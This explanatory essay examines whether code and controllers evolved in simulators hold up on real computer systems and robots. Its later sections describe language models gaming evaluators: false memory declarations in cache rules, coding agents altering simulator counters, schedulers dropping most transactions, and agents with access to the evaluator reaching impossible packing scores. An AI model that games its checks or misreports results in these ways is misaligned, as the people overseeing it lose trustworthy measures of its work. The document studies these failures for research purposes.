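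His doubts are about what the verifiers measure. Systems researchers and companies have overfitted to benchmarks for decades, he writes, and he singles out TPC-C, a long-established database test that he considers mostly meaningless because it is so unlike real workloads. He also thinks researchers too often improve a number without asking whether it matters. In his view, choosing the right problem was already the hard part, and it becomes a larger share of the work as optimisation gets faster. He fears the result could be "100x more papers and 10x less insight".

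This objection would stand even if every simulator were perfect. Cheng and colleagues define verification as running a system on "representative workloads", but a search can improve steadily on a workload unlike any that people actually run. The objection is strongest against academic work that relies on public benchmarks, and much weaker against Google's scheduler, because Google used its own jobs and optimised a quantity it pays for. Brooker's criticism of TPC-C doesn't automatically apply to TPC-H, the benchmark used in the PostgreSQL work, but whether TPC-H is representative also needs checking.

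A workload can also stop being representative after a program is deployed. Hamadanian and colleagues compared Glia with a router that a senior researcher had spent two weeks designing for one workload. They then simulated a larger model, newer GPUs and much longer prompts, with a limit on how long users waited for the first word of a reply. Under these conditions, the researcher's router did worse than the simple baselines. It stayed within the limit only up to 1.5 requests per second, while a router that Glia designed for the new conditions did so up to 7.

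Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOPOIESIS*, report a similar problem with rules for allocating GPUs to language models. A rule tuned for steady traffic had 40% lower throughput than an adaptive rule when traffic came in bursts, and a rule tuned for bursts lost 35% in steady periods. They therefore keep the search running while the system serves users. It regularly records recent traffic, evolves new rules on it and installs any that look better. This keeps the workload current, but every replacement still depends on the evaluator. Jiang and colleagues call their evaluator "highly calibrated", but the system would install bad rules if the evaluator became inaccurate.

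The database work, which shares several authors with the ADRS papers, supports a narrower version of the verifier claim, in which performance is easy to verify when the evaluator can run the real system on the right workload. Otherwise, building a good verifier may be as hard as the original problem, a point Cheng and colleagues make about several existing shortcuts. They now describe the evaluator as the main obstacle to using ADRS on databases, and they found that the standard estimate for comparing index advisers could rank them incorrectly.

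### Why published successes don't give a success rate

Google's scheduler and Glia's router both worked on real machines, but two successes don't show that most simulator winners do. Publication bias can badly mislead readers, because people report successes more readily than failures. A company has little reason to announce a scheduler that did well in simulation and badly in a trial. A research group whose router fails on real GPUs will probably correct the simulator, run the search again and report the version that works.

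Let p be the true share of simulator winners that also succeed on the real system. Suppose that teams publish a share a of their successes and a share b of their failures. Then

share of successes among published trials = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If teams published 80% of their successes and 10% of their failures, to take hypothetical figures, a true success rate of 30% would appear as 77% in the published results, and a true rate of 60% would appear as 92%. If nobody published failures, the published rate would be 100% whatever the true rate was. Reading more papers doesn't correct this bias, because it doesn't depend on the number of trials.

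Publication can also exaggerate the size of the successes. If two groups test equally good programs on real machines, and the one that gets a lucky measurement is more likely to publish, the average published gain will be too high, for the same reason that the top score in a search is too high. Brooker, an experienced engineer, complains that researchers already put too much energy into gaming the publishing system and expects AI to make this worse. This is an opinion rather than a measurement, but the problem could grow because a search that costs $30 can give people many more results to choose from when deciding what to write up.

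The published work includes some failures. Cheng and colleagues report that their searches did not improve on the human solution for moving data between clouds, but a failed search does not show how often a program that wins in simulation performs worse than expected on the real system. The index adviser results are more informative, because a better estimate went with slower queries. That failure was probably reported partly because the paper also offered a remedy.

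Still, a published success proves that transfer is possible under particular conditions, and its details can suggest why. To estimate how often transfer happens, researchers would need a list of every winner tried on the real system, chosen before anyone knew the results. The PostgreSQL project must have produced a small list like this, since the best rules from different simulators went into the real database in each of its five rounds. Publishing the simulated and measured performance of all these rules would show how large the simulation gap was and how often the simulators ranked two rules in the right order. Google could do the same for each scheduling function it has tried on live machines.

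## How well have controllers evolved in simulation worked on real robots?

Roboticists have published many paired simulation and real-world results of the kind missing for computer systems. Since the 1990s they have evolved *controllers*, the programs or formulas that decide how a robot moves, in simulation and then run the best ones on physical robots. They call the difference in performance the reality gap. Most of these experiments adjusted the numbers in a fixed formula or the connections of a neural network, so they give direct evidence about selection by simulator score but only indirect evidence about evolved code.

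### A four-legged robot

In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) compared simulated and real performance on a small four-legged robot with eight motors. Each motor follows a sine wave, and two numbers between 0 and 1 set the shape of all the waves. A controller's score is the distance the robot covers in ten seconds. Over ten runs of the search, the best controllers averaged 1.29 m in simulation and 0.41 m on the robot.

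The averages don't show how poorly the simulator scores predicted each winner's performance on the robot. The standard deviation was 0.06 m in simulation and 0.43 m on the robot, so the ten winners had nearly the same score, but some must have walked fairly well and others hardly at all. One cause was slipping feet. Small errors also grew quickly in gaits that kept the robot off balance.

Only two numbers varied between controllers, so Mouret and colleagues could map the whole search space, using 5,500 tests on the robot and 5,500 in simulation. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one had a single important peak. In one corner of the space, controllers scored very well in simulation and very badly on the robot. Elsewhere, many controllers covered more than 0.9 m in both, about as far as hand-tuned ones. The simulator was accurate for part of the space, but nothing kept a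 search based only on simulated distance within that part.

### Learning where the simulator is wrong

The *transferability approach*, which the same researchers developed, leaves the simulator as it is and adds a model that predicts how far simulation and reality will disagree for each controller. It works as follows:

1. Run a few controllers both in simulation and on the robot.
2. For each one, measure how far the robot's path differs from the simulated path, by adding up the squared distances between them at successive moments.
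3. Fit a model that predicts this difference for untested controllers. Its inputs are three features of the simulated run: the distance covered, the average height of the body and the final heading.
4. Evolve controllers for both simulated distance and predicted agreement, and keep the best compromises.
5. Every 20 generations, test the most unusual controller in the population on the robot and update the model.
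6. At the end, choose the controller with the longest simulated distance among those whose predicted agreement is above a set threshold.

The model is a simple weighted average of the differences measured so far:

predicted difference = Σ_i w_i d_i / Σ_i w_i

Here d_i is the measured difference for tested controller i, and the weight w_i is smaller the less that controller behaves like the new one. Suppose w_i is one over the squared distance between the two controllers' features. If one tested controller is at distance 1 with a difference of 0.8, and another is at distance 2 with a difference of 0.1, their weights are 1 and 0.25, and the predicted difference for the new controller is 0.66.

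In *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (Cully and Mouret, 2013), the resulting controller covered 1.19 m in simulation and 1.09 m on the robot. That was 0.10 m less than the ordinary search achieved in simulation, but 0.68 m more on the robot. It took only 11 tests on the robot. Cully and Mouret also report 200,000 simulated evaluations, although the 200 generations of 40 controllers described in the 2013 paper come to only 8,000 per run.

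Three other ways of using a few robot tests did worse. One evolved controllers directly on the robot with 20 tests, and another improved the simulator's winner through ten small adjustments on the robot. The third fitted a model to predict real distance directly. Mouret and colleagues argue that this amounts to building a new simulator from a handful of tests. Predicting how much the simulator and the robot disagree can be much easier, since a simple rule such as "very rapid gaits don't transfer" may account for most of the disagreement.

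The approach avoids controllers that the simulator models badly, even when they work well on the real robot. The best real gaits covered about 1.5 m, roughly 0.4 m more than the gait it found. Nygaard, Martin and colleagues (2018) warn in *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations* that such methods may draw the search towards simple behaviour that is easy to simulate.

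They evolved gaits for a different four-legged robot entirely in hardware. Each experiment took 192 tests of at most a minute, or about three hours of walking. Even scores measured on the real robot held only under the test conditions. When they lowered the supply voltage from 14.8 to 12 volts, as a draining battery would, gaits evolved at the higher voltage lost up to 38% of their speed and 17% of their stability. Evolving again at the lower voltage restored comparable performance at low and moderate speeds.

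### Noise and feedback

Nick Jakobi proposed an older remedy in 1997. In his "minimal simulations", the developer models only the few features a controller needs and randomly varies everything else, in what he called an envelope of noise. Suppose gait A covers 1.4 m when the floor's friction is close to the simulator's usual value and 0.2 m otherwise, while gait B always covers 1.0 m. In an ordinary simulator, A scores higher and is selected. If the simulator varies the friction so that only one trial in four is close to the usual value, A averages 0.5 m and B is selected instead.

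Jakobi's method worked for a six-legged robot. But Mouret and colleagues object that he gave no general rule for choosing what to vary or by how much, so finding the right noise can take many experiments. Knowing where to add noise is especially hard for a walking robot.

Duarte, Costa and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots*, evolved neural networks in a noisy simulator to steer boats 60 cm long, then tested them outdoors. The simulator left out fluid dynamics. They based the boats' simulated motion on measurements of one real boat, then added random sensor and motor errors and random water currents. They ran the highest-scoring networks on eight boats in a semi-enclosed stretch of water in Lisbon, where the boats drifted twice as fast as in the simulator.

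How well the controllers worked on real boats depended on the task. When the boats had to travel to a series of points, they arrived at about the same times as in simulation. When they had to spread out and stay 20 m from their nearest neighbour, all three controllers had an error of about 1 m in simulation. On the water, the best had an error of 2 m and the other two did considerably worse, because the real boats circled more widely to hold their positions. When the boats had to gather in one group, one controller did better than in simulation, one did worse and one did about the same. When they had to patrol an area, the real boats did better than the simulated ones because some of them were faster.

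Duarte and colleagues conclude that the controllers transferred successfully. That is fair if success means that the boats could do the jobs, though most of the comparisons had three trials or fewer per controller. The spreading task also shows that a simulator can produce a working controller even when its scores don't identify the best of three.

A controller can make up for some simulator errors if it responds to what the robot senses. In *Evolved embodied phase coordination enables robust quadruped robot locomotion*, Nordmoen, Nygaard and colleagues (2019) evolved two versions of a walking controller. One followed a fixed rhythm, and the other sped up or slowed down each leg according to the force on its foot. The researchers tested the five best controllers of each kind ten times on the real robot.

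The fixed-rhythm controller walked much further than the feedback controller in simulation, but the gap was smaller on the real robot. In the second half of the 20-second test, once the feedback controller had settled into a rhythm, the two covered about the same distance, and the feedback controller was steadier. Nordmoen and colleagues suspect that the fixed-rhythm controller had overfitted to the simulator, but they say the feedback controller may also have needed a longer search.

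### Correlations across controllers

Comparing one winning controller's scores in simulation and on a real robot measures the simulation gap, but researchers need to run several controllers in both settings to see whether the two rank them in the same order. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) did this in *Sim2Real Predictivity* with nine neural networks that steer a wheeled robot around obstacles. They loaded a 3D scan of a real room into the Habitat simulator and made 810 runs, half of them on the robot. The robot runs took about 40 hours.

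Their measure, the Sim2Real Correlation Coefficient, is the ordinary Pearson correlation between simulated scores s_i and real scores r_i:

SRCC = Σ(s_i − s̄)(r_i − r̄) / √(Σ(s_i − s̄)² × Σ(r_i − r̄)²)

The correlation between simulator scores and real scores is 1 if they form a rising straight line when plotted against each other, even if the simulator greatly overestimates performance throughout. It is around 0 if the simulator's scores don't predict the real ones.

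With the settings of a 2019 competition, the correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.18 for the share of successful trips, partly because all but one of the networks succeeded almost every time in simulation, so their scores hardly differed. For a score that also rewards short routes, the correlation was 0.603, and the simulator put 9 of the 36 pairs of networks in the wrong order. Simulation predicted real performance poorly partly because simulated robots could slide along walls.

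Kadian and colleagues then tried the simulator with sliding on and off and with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination, no sliding and no random error, raised the correlations to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the route score, and cut the reversed pairs to five. This suggests that their simulated random error did not resemble the real robot's errors closely enough to help. The improved correlations are probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the settings and measured the improvement on the same nine networks in the same room.

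The published scores also show that correlation is different from identifying the best network. Even under the old settings, the network that did best on the robot ranked first in simulation, with 0.81 against 0.80 for two others. On the robot, the three scored 0.74, 0.61 and 0.58. The simulated gap was so small that chance could have put a much worse network first.

Two other measures look more directly at order. Spearman's correlation compares ranks:

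ρ = 1 − 6Σd_i² / (n(n² − 1))

where d_i is the difference between controller i's simulated and real ranks, and n is the number of controllers. The other, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), takes account of how costly the mistakes are. As *SimFoundry* (2026) explains it, one finds for each controller all the others that the simulator places on the wrong side of it, takes the largest real difference in score among them, and averages these values over all the controllers. Swapping two nearly equal controllers adds little to MMRV, while swapping a good one with a bad one adds a lot. For the route scores above, it falls from about 0.11 to below 0.05 with the better settings.

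*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) applies all three measures to three simulators. It compares five *policies*, or trained controllers, that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The researchers ran 1,115 real trials on nine tabletop tasks while changing the lighting and image quality, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the objects.

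When the lighting and image quality changed, for example, the policies ranked E, C, A, D, B on the real robot and C, B, A, E, D in the simulator VLA-Arena. The ranks differ by 3, 1, 0, 1 and 3, so their squares sum to 20 and Spearman's ρ is 0. The averages over all the kinds of change were better. The last column counts how often the same policy came first in the simulator and on the robot.

| Simulator | Spearman | Pearson | MMRV | Same winner |
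|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 | 3 of 4 |
| SIMPLER | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.128 | 2 of 3 |
| REALM | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.030 | 3 of 4 |

REALM was the best on all three measures, but the policy VLA-Arena ranked first was the best in the real world just as often. This is weak evidence that either simulator can identify the best policy, since both ranked the same policy first every time. With only five policies, a random order would also reach a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time. The real ranking is uncertain too, because each policy had only about 45 real trials per kind of change. For a policy that succeeds half the time, that gives the measured success rate a standard error of around 7 percentage points.

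Some recent simulators predict real-world performance much better in their developers' own tests. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes a neural network that generates what the robot's cameras would see after each movement. Across eight policies on a public leaderboard of real-robot results, its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with the real ones, and agreement improved as the number of trials grew. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.91 for four types of policy on three tasks. Its data points also cover several levels of difficulty, so some of that correlation may arise because hard conditions are hard both in simulation and on real robots. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong correlations on four tasks, with slightly higher scores in simulation, but the starting positions in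 its tests came from the same distribution as the simulator's training data.

Other checks provide much less evidence. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compares simulation with reality on one task and three policies. Two of the policies succeeded in both settings, and the third failed in both. A simulator could produce these results and still be useless for comparing two good policies.

A high correlation for one set-up may not hold for another. In *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), scores on a general benchmark had a correlation of −0.475 with real performance on four tasks, so higher scores tended to go with worse real results. Scores from simulations built to match the real set-ups had a correlation of 0.895.

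The main weakness of all this evidence for code search is that most of these tests compare a few policies that differ widely in design or training, while a search has to choose among hundreds of related variants with similar scores. As the earlier calculation showed, a correlation can be much weaker among the top scorers.

### Robot code written by language models

Researchers have tested some robot code written by language models on hardware, but much of the work closest to evolutionary code search has stayed in simulation. Guo and colleagues evolved their 59-line Lunar Lander program entirely in simulation. An engineer can read its rules, which include speed and tilt thresholds for three ranges of altitude, but these can still be wrong for a real vehicle with noisy sensors or slow engines. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) describes a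 method that also gives the language model images of a controller's behaviour. It reports results comparable to PPO, the trial-and-error method Guo and colleagues used for comparison, but its experiments cover only two standard control benchmarks and no physical robot.

*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest hardware result for evolved code. A language model writes several *reward functions*, the code that awards points to a neural network while it learns to control the robot. The system trains a network in simulation with each function, and the language model uses the results to write better ones. The evolved code is used only in training, and the robot runs the trained network. Because a network can score well in simulation by overworking the motors, the prompt also asks for reward terms that encourage safe, smooth movement.

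The system then chooses which physical properties to vary during training. Roboticists call this variation *domain randomization*, and it is a modern form of Jakobi's noise. The system changes one property at a time, such as friction, and records the range over which the first trained network still works. The language model chooses narrower ranges within those limits, and the system trains new networks under the varied conditions. This procedure partly answers the objection that Jakobi had no general method for choosing the noise.

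On a real four-legged robot, the resulting networks moved 34% faster and 20% further than those trained with a human-designed reward and human-chosen ranges. On a robot hand, the best network turned a cube nearly 300% more than the human-designed version in the same time. But Ma and colleagues could not easily pick the best network in simulation, because each had trained under different random conditions. They tested all the networks on the robots and reported both the best and the average. The cube figure is for the best network, so it was selected partly using real measurements.

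In *HexaShell* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the code that moves the robot a few lines at a time, looking at the result before it continues. On real two-armed robots, it succeeded in 76 of 90 attempts at nine tasks, such as stacking blocks and sorting pens from soft toys. Success ranged from 5 out of 10 to 10 out of 10 across tasks, and another language model judged each attempt. These results don't measure how well simulated gains transfer, because the real tasks were different from the simulated ones and the model wrote new code during each attempt instead of reusing a program that had won a search.

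An earlier version of the system was much closer to evolutionary search. After each failed attempt in simulation, a language model wrote or repaired tools for that task and tried the same layout again. After 769 rounds, the system had produced about 78,000 lines of code. When Gao and colleagues froze this code and reran it on the 420 simulated episodes used to develop it, it passed only 152 (36%). An audit found that the tools for seven tasks contained object sizes copied from the scenes.

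A simulated success may not recur even in the same simulator. A tool could pass an episode by luck, or a later repair could break what an earlier one had fixed. Rerunning the whole final program on old and new episodes would catch both problems before anyone tried the code on a robot.

### What carries over to computer systems

The four-legged robot's loss of two-thirds of its simulated distance doesn't indicate how much performance a cache rule will lose, because caches have no equivalent of slipping feet. But the method for finding where the simulator is wrong can also be applied to caches. An engineer could run ten evolved cache rules on a real machine, fit a model of the gap between simulated and real performance, and prefer rules with a high simulated score and a small predicted gap.

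That model would need different inputs, though. The robot model used only features of simulated behaviour. In a cache simulator that ignores running time, two rules that discard the same items would have the same features even if one ran more slowly. The engineer would have to add a measurement from outside the simulator, such as the rule's running time on a real processor. Free-form code is also harder to cover with a few tests than a gait defined by two numbers, because a new variant may use a mechanism that no tested variant had.

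The correlation measures need no such changes, and collecting the data should often be easier for computer systems than for robots. Each robot trip in Kadian and colleagues' study took about six minutes and needed a human supervisor, whereas a server can replay a workload unattended and many identical servers can run at once. Even the slow PostgreSQL test described earlier takes little more than an hour, so measuring twenty evolved rules would take about a day on one machine. Testing a scheduler that runs a whole data centre is harder, because a test may last weeks and a failure affects other people's jobs.

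Computer systems have a problem similar to that of off-balance gaits. In a simple queue with random arrivals and service times, the average response time is the service time divided by (1 − the share of time the server is busy). If a simulator puts that share at 50% when it is really 55%, it underestimates the response time by only 10%. If it puts the share at 90% when it is really 95%, the real response time is twice the prediction. Variants that save money by keeping machines almost fully busy are therefore among those whose simulated response times most need checking on real hardware.

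## How does selection on a simulator score produce gamed or unsafe code?

Some variants score well because of the way the evaluator works, without running a cache or a data centre any better. A *score exploit* is behaviour that raises the fitness score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. How exploits and dangerous faults get into evolved code depends largely on what the evaluator checks. There are four main routes:

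- The code corrupts the simulator's accounting, for example by declaring that it uses less memory than it does.
- The code does something that the simulator allows and reality does not, such as reading future requests from a recorded trace.
- The code neglects a duty that the score leaves out. A scheduler can look fast if it never runs the slow jobs.
- The code contains a dangerous fault that the tests never trigger. Such a fault doesn't raise the score, so it isn't strictly an exploit, but selection does nothing to remove it.

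### A cache that held too much

Before settling on Vulcan's design, Dwivedula and colleagues let the language model Claude Opus 4.5 write entire cache rules for the simulator libCacheSim, including the data structures and bookkeeping. The search ran for fifty iterations and scored each rule on ten recordings of storage traffic.

A cache rule has to store data about each object, such as when it was last requested, and this data takes up memory too. libCacheSim doesn't measure this memory. Each rule declares how many bytes it uses per object, and the simulator uses that number when it checks whether another object will fit. Several of the evolved rules, including the best one, declared 16 bytes but used up to 40.

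Suppose a cache has 1,000,000 bytes and every object takes 100. If the simulator counts 16 bytes of metadata per object, each object appears to need 116 bytes, and the simulator lets in 8,620 objects. If the metadata actually takes 40 bytes, each object needs 140, and only 7,142 fit. The faulty rule is therefore tested with 21% more objects in the cache than it should have.

The effect on the score can be large. Suppose users request 10,000 different objects at random, each equally often. Past requests then don't help predict the next one, so no rule can beat another, and the hit rate is the share of the objects that are in the cache. The false declaration raises the hit rate from 71.4% to 86.2%, which roughly halves the misses, although the rule is no better.

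For objects of s bytes, the simulator accepts (s + 40)/(s + 16) times as many as would actually fit. At 4,096 bytes, a common size for a storage block, the excess is only 0.6%. The same mistake could determine the result of a search for a cache of short messages and hardly matter for a cache of disk blocks.

How much it mattered in this search is unclear. After repairing the faults by hand, Dwivedula and colleagues found that the best rule improved on FIFO by 1.2% to 13.66%, about as much as several human-designed rules. In their appendix, they report 3% to 5.1% for the unrepaired rules and attribute part of that to the false declarations. Removing an unfair advantage should not raise the top of the range, so the two sets of figures probably come from different comparisons.

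On a real machine, the false declaration would also be unsafe. The 8,620 objects and their notes would take up 1,206,800 bytes in a cache with a limit of a million. If the operator had given the rest of the memory to other programs, the cache might crash them or slow them down.

Dwivedula and colleagues then gave the same model more freedom by running it in Claude Code, a coding agent that can search files, edit them and run commands. Of the ten rules produced this way, none exploited the memory declaration, but four altered counters inside libCacheSim that rules are only allowed to read. The simulator gives rules direct access to values such as the number of hits and misses, so a rule could improve its score by lowering the miss count, regardless of how well it managed the cache.

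The alteration that Dwivedula and colleagues describe in most detail appeared in several rules, including the best. These rules stored the current time in a field that the simulator maintains for each object. This broke the simulator's interface and could have caused errors in any other code that relied on the field, but they don't report that this or any other alteration raised a rule's score.

An older and much cruder case appears in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers whose evolutionary searches had surprised them. It involves GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code. In one experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct answers, which the researchers had stored in text files. One variant deleted the files, and the evaluator, with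 nothing left to compare against, gave every variant a perfect score.

### Motion from nowhere

Physics simulators offer many ways to score well through physically impossible behavior. In 1994, Karl Sims published work on virtual creatures made of connected blocks. Lehman and colleagues report that some of the creatures he evolved for swimming reached unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. The simulator used Euler's method, which advances time in steps and treats each part's velocity and the force on it as constant during a step.

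A weight on a spring shows why twitching can pay under this method. If the weight oscillates at angular frequency ω and each step lasts Δt, then

energy after a step = energy before × (1 + (ωΔt)²)

The energy of a weight on an ideal spring stays constant. When ωΔt is 0.01, the simulated energy grows by 1% over 100 steps, which a developer would hardly notice. When the weight oscillates ten times as fast, the energy grows by 1% in every step and reaches 2.7 times its starting value after 100 steps. Such an error adds a lot of energy to a fast twitch and almost none to an ordinary swimming stroke, so selecting for speed favours twitching.

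In a later experiment with soft robots, the variants could even affect the simulator's accuracy. To save time, the simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells, and the search produced creatures with only a few. Their lowest cells could sink into the ground during one long step, before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, and the repeated pushes made the creatures vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The researchers had to raise the minimum size, increase the damping on the ground and change how the simulator set its time step.

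Nobody planned to build these creatures, but the same kind of error can produce a dangerous design. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved control software for a system that stops aircraft on a carrier by braking a cable. Solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They applied so much force that the number became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot. On a real carrier, these controllers could have destroyed the aircraft.

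In simulators of computer systems, the impossible behaviour usually consists of using information that a rule wouldn't have in deployment. Some of the early PostgreSQL simulators, for example, let a rule inspect every page in memory. A recorded trace also contains future requests. If a cache rule could read ahead in the trace, it could keep exactly the objects users were about to request, and its miss rate would be impossible to match in deployment.

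### Work left undone

A variant can follow all of the simulator's rules and still skip part of its job. A SIGOPS article by the Berkeley group behind ADRS mentions, without giving figures, a load balancer that appeared to perform well but was dropping some of its work. This case fits poorly with the group's claim that optimisations rarely change what a system does. Counting the tasks that go in and come out is an easy check, but someone has to think to add it.

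Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, measured the same problem in a task from the Berkeley group's benchmark. A program has to order database transactions so that they all finish as early as possible, and its score is

1,000,000 / (1 + makespan)

where the makespan is the time until the last transaction finishes. The evaluator uses three workloads of 100 transactions each. It checks that the transactions in a schedule form a valid sequence, but never that all 100 are there.

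Oved and colleagues ran three search methods 40 times each, with 200 iterations per run. These were the best programs:

| Search method | Score | Makespan | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |

AdaEvolve's program ran one transaction from each workload and skipped the other 99. Its score was almost five times EvoX's, which is likely to make people suspicious. OpenEvolve's program completed two workloads but dropped about 45 transactions from the third, and it scored only 13% higher than EvoX's. This exploit is more worrying because a 13% gain looks like ordinary progress.

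Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the extreme exploit, so a researcher who made three runs would have had about a 15% chance of seeing it. Those two runs still changed the ranking of the search methods. AdaEvolve's average score per run was 4,766, ahead of 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve. If both exploiting runs scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which on their own would have put AdaEvolve last.

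Oved and colleagues left the exploits in their results so that others could compare the results with earlier work. Cheng and colleagues' best average on their transaction task was 4,239. A complete schedule can reach that score, since EvoX's program scored higher without dropping any transactions. But if Cheng and colleagues' evaluator also accepted incomplete schedules, we can't tell from the score alone whether their programs ran every transaction.

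Programs evolved by GenProg exploited similar gaps in their evaluators years earlier. In a test of sorting programs, the evaluator checked only whether the output was in order, so a variant that always returned an empty list passed. In another project, the evaluator limited how much processor time a program could use, and some variants stayed under the limit by sleeping forever.

A score can also omit the duty to leave other programs alone. In a 1997 university tournament for five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, one evolved player won many games by placing a mark extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their stored boards to include the mark, ran out of memory and crashed. These wins counted under the tournament's rules. A cloud scheduler that finished its own jobs sooner by crashing other customers' jobs would also score well if the evaluator measured only the scheduler's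 own jobs.

### Faults that the tests never reach

Counting the transactions would expose the faulty schedulers, because they drop work while the evaluator is running them. Other faults don't show up during the search. The second-best of the ten rules from the coding agent contained a *double free*, an error in which a program returns the same memory to the system twice. Another part of the program may be using that memory by then, so the second return can crash the program or silently corrupt its data.

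libCacheSim can remove an object in two ways. It can evict an object to make room for a new one, or it can delete a particular object on request. The evaluator of Dwivedula and colleagues only ever evicted objects, and the fault was in the code for deleting them. In a working cache, that code might run when a user takes down a photograph. The rule could behave perfectly for hours and then crash at the first deletion. Rules with memory faults also got through the fifty-iteration search without crashing, for the same reason: the tests ran only part of the code.

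More testing of the same kind would not have found the double free, because replaying more evictions never runs the deletion code. More tests do help with a fault that occurs rarely. If it strikes with probability q on each request, then

chance that a test of n requests misses it = (1 − q)^n

A fault that occurs once in ten million requests has a 90% chance of not appearing in a test of one million. In a service that handles 10,000 requests a second, it would occur about every 17 minutes.

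A fault can spread even if it doesn't affect the score. The rule with the double free was otherwise good, so a search would likely use it as a parent, and its children could inherit the fault. When running time is part of the score, selection can even favour unsafe code. A variant that skips a check for invalid input finishes slightly sooner, and it loses no points if all the test input is valid. Concerns like these led Dwivedula and colleagues to have the model write its rules in a restricted language that rules out memory faults.

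### How an accident spreads

Words such as "cheating" and "gaming" suggest that something is trying to beat the evaluator. Selection can produce the same result from accidents. Suppose 10% of the variants in a search contain an accidental accounting mistake that raises their scores, and the search therefore picks each of them as a parent twice as often as a variant without it. If children copy their parents' accounting, then

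odds of the mistake after g generations = 2^g × odds at the start

where the odds are the share of variants with the mistake divided by the share without it. They start at 1/9. After five generations 78% of the variants have the mistake, and after ten 99% do. If the mistake had no effect on the score, its share would stay at about 10%.

Selection can be far stronger than this. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes a search whose islands hold at most five programs each. The search draws 70% of parents from the top fifth by score and the rest from the other programs. On a full island, the top fifth is a single program, so an exploit that ranks first would be about nine times as likely to become a parent as any other program there. The language model may also spread the exploit, because simulator results guide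 which designs the model explores next, as Hwang and colleagues point out.

Simple self-copying programs provide a striking example of apparent deceit without intent. Charles Ofria wanted to study how these programs coped with frequent mutations, without letting them evolve to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, his system paused, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and removed it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise again.

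Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs and to copy quickly everywhere else. He gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, which helped but didn't solve the problem. The organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their copying, but only some of the time, so some of them passed the test and copied faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each line of descent and removing any organism that copied faster than its ancestors.

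These organisms could not understand that they were in a test, but mutations happened to make some of them stop copying when they received the test inputs. The test removed their faster relatives, which kept copying. A code search could select for the same pattern if a cache rule behaved differently on recorded traffic than on live traffic.

### When the model can read the evaluator

A language model that reads the evaluator may spot an exploit and write code for it directly, whereas random mutation can only find one by chance. Models commonly have this access in systems research. According to the Berkeley group's SIGOPS article, the first prompt in an ADRS search includes the simulator's code, with markers around the part the model should change.

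Ishibashi and colleagues gave coding agents even more access. Their system, Vesper, gives each agent its own copy of a repository containing both the algorithm and the evaluation code. The agents worked on the 26-circle packing problem described earlier, in a unit square. After each evaluation, a second agent read the new program and rejected it if it seemed to exploit the evaluator.

With gpt-5.2-codex, the reviewer rejected 7.8% of programs in one set-up and 16.6% in another. With the smaller gpt-5.1-codex-mini, it rejected none. When the reviewer was turned off, the larger model's top recorded score exceeded 10 billion. That score is impossible, because no circle in the square can have a radius above 0.5, so the radii of 26 circles can't total more than 13. The best genuine results were about 2.636.

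At these rates, exploits are no longer rare. If 8% of variants contain one, the chance that a hundred independent variants include none is about 1 in 4,000. At the earlier example's rate of 1 in 500, that chance was 82%.

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often. They tested two models from one company on one task, with two runs per set-up. The smaller model did all the reviewing, so the number of exploits depends on its judgement. The difference between the two models is still probably real. With the reviewer off, the smaller model's top scores stayed just below 2.636, so it doesn't seem to have produced any gross exploits that the reviewer missed.

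They also ran gpt-5.2-codex in OpenEvolve, where it returned code in single responses and couldn't look through the repository. It wrote about 1,500 programs per run, and the highest recorded score was 2.541, which is within the possible range. The same model produced impossible scores when it worked as an agent with access to the repository. Access may not be the whole reason for the difference, because the agents could also run and debug their code over many steps. A fair test would give the same agent the same tools, with and without access to the evaluator's code.

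The exploits didn't stop the larger model from finding genuine packings in the runs without a reviewer, though Ishibashi and colleagues warn that a single exploit with an inflated score can dominate parent selection and make the rest of the search meaningless. These packings scored 2.63599, as good as the best with a reviewer, and the researchers could recover them by discarding every score above 3. For most simulators, nobody knows the highest genuine score, so a researcher couldn't set such a limit with much confidence.

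Reading the evaluator also has advantages. The coding agents that wrote cache rules could study libCacheSim's code, and none repeated the false memory declaration that the simpler search had made. In Ishibashi and colleagues' experiments, the agents found much better packings than OpenEvolve did with the same model and number of tokens. Hiding the evaluator could therefore reduce exploits but lead to more accidental mistakes and weaker programs.

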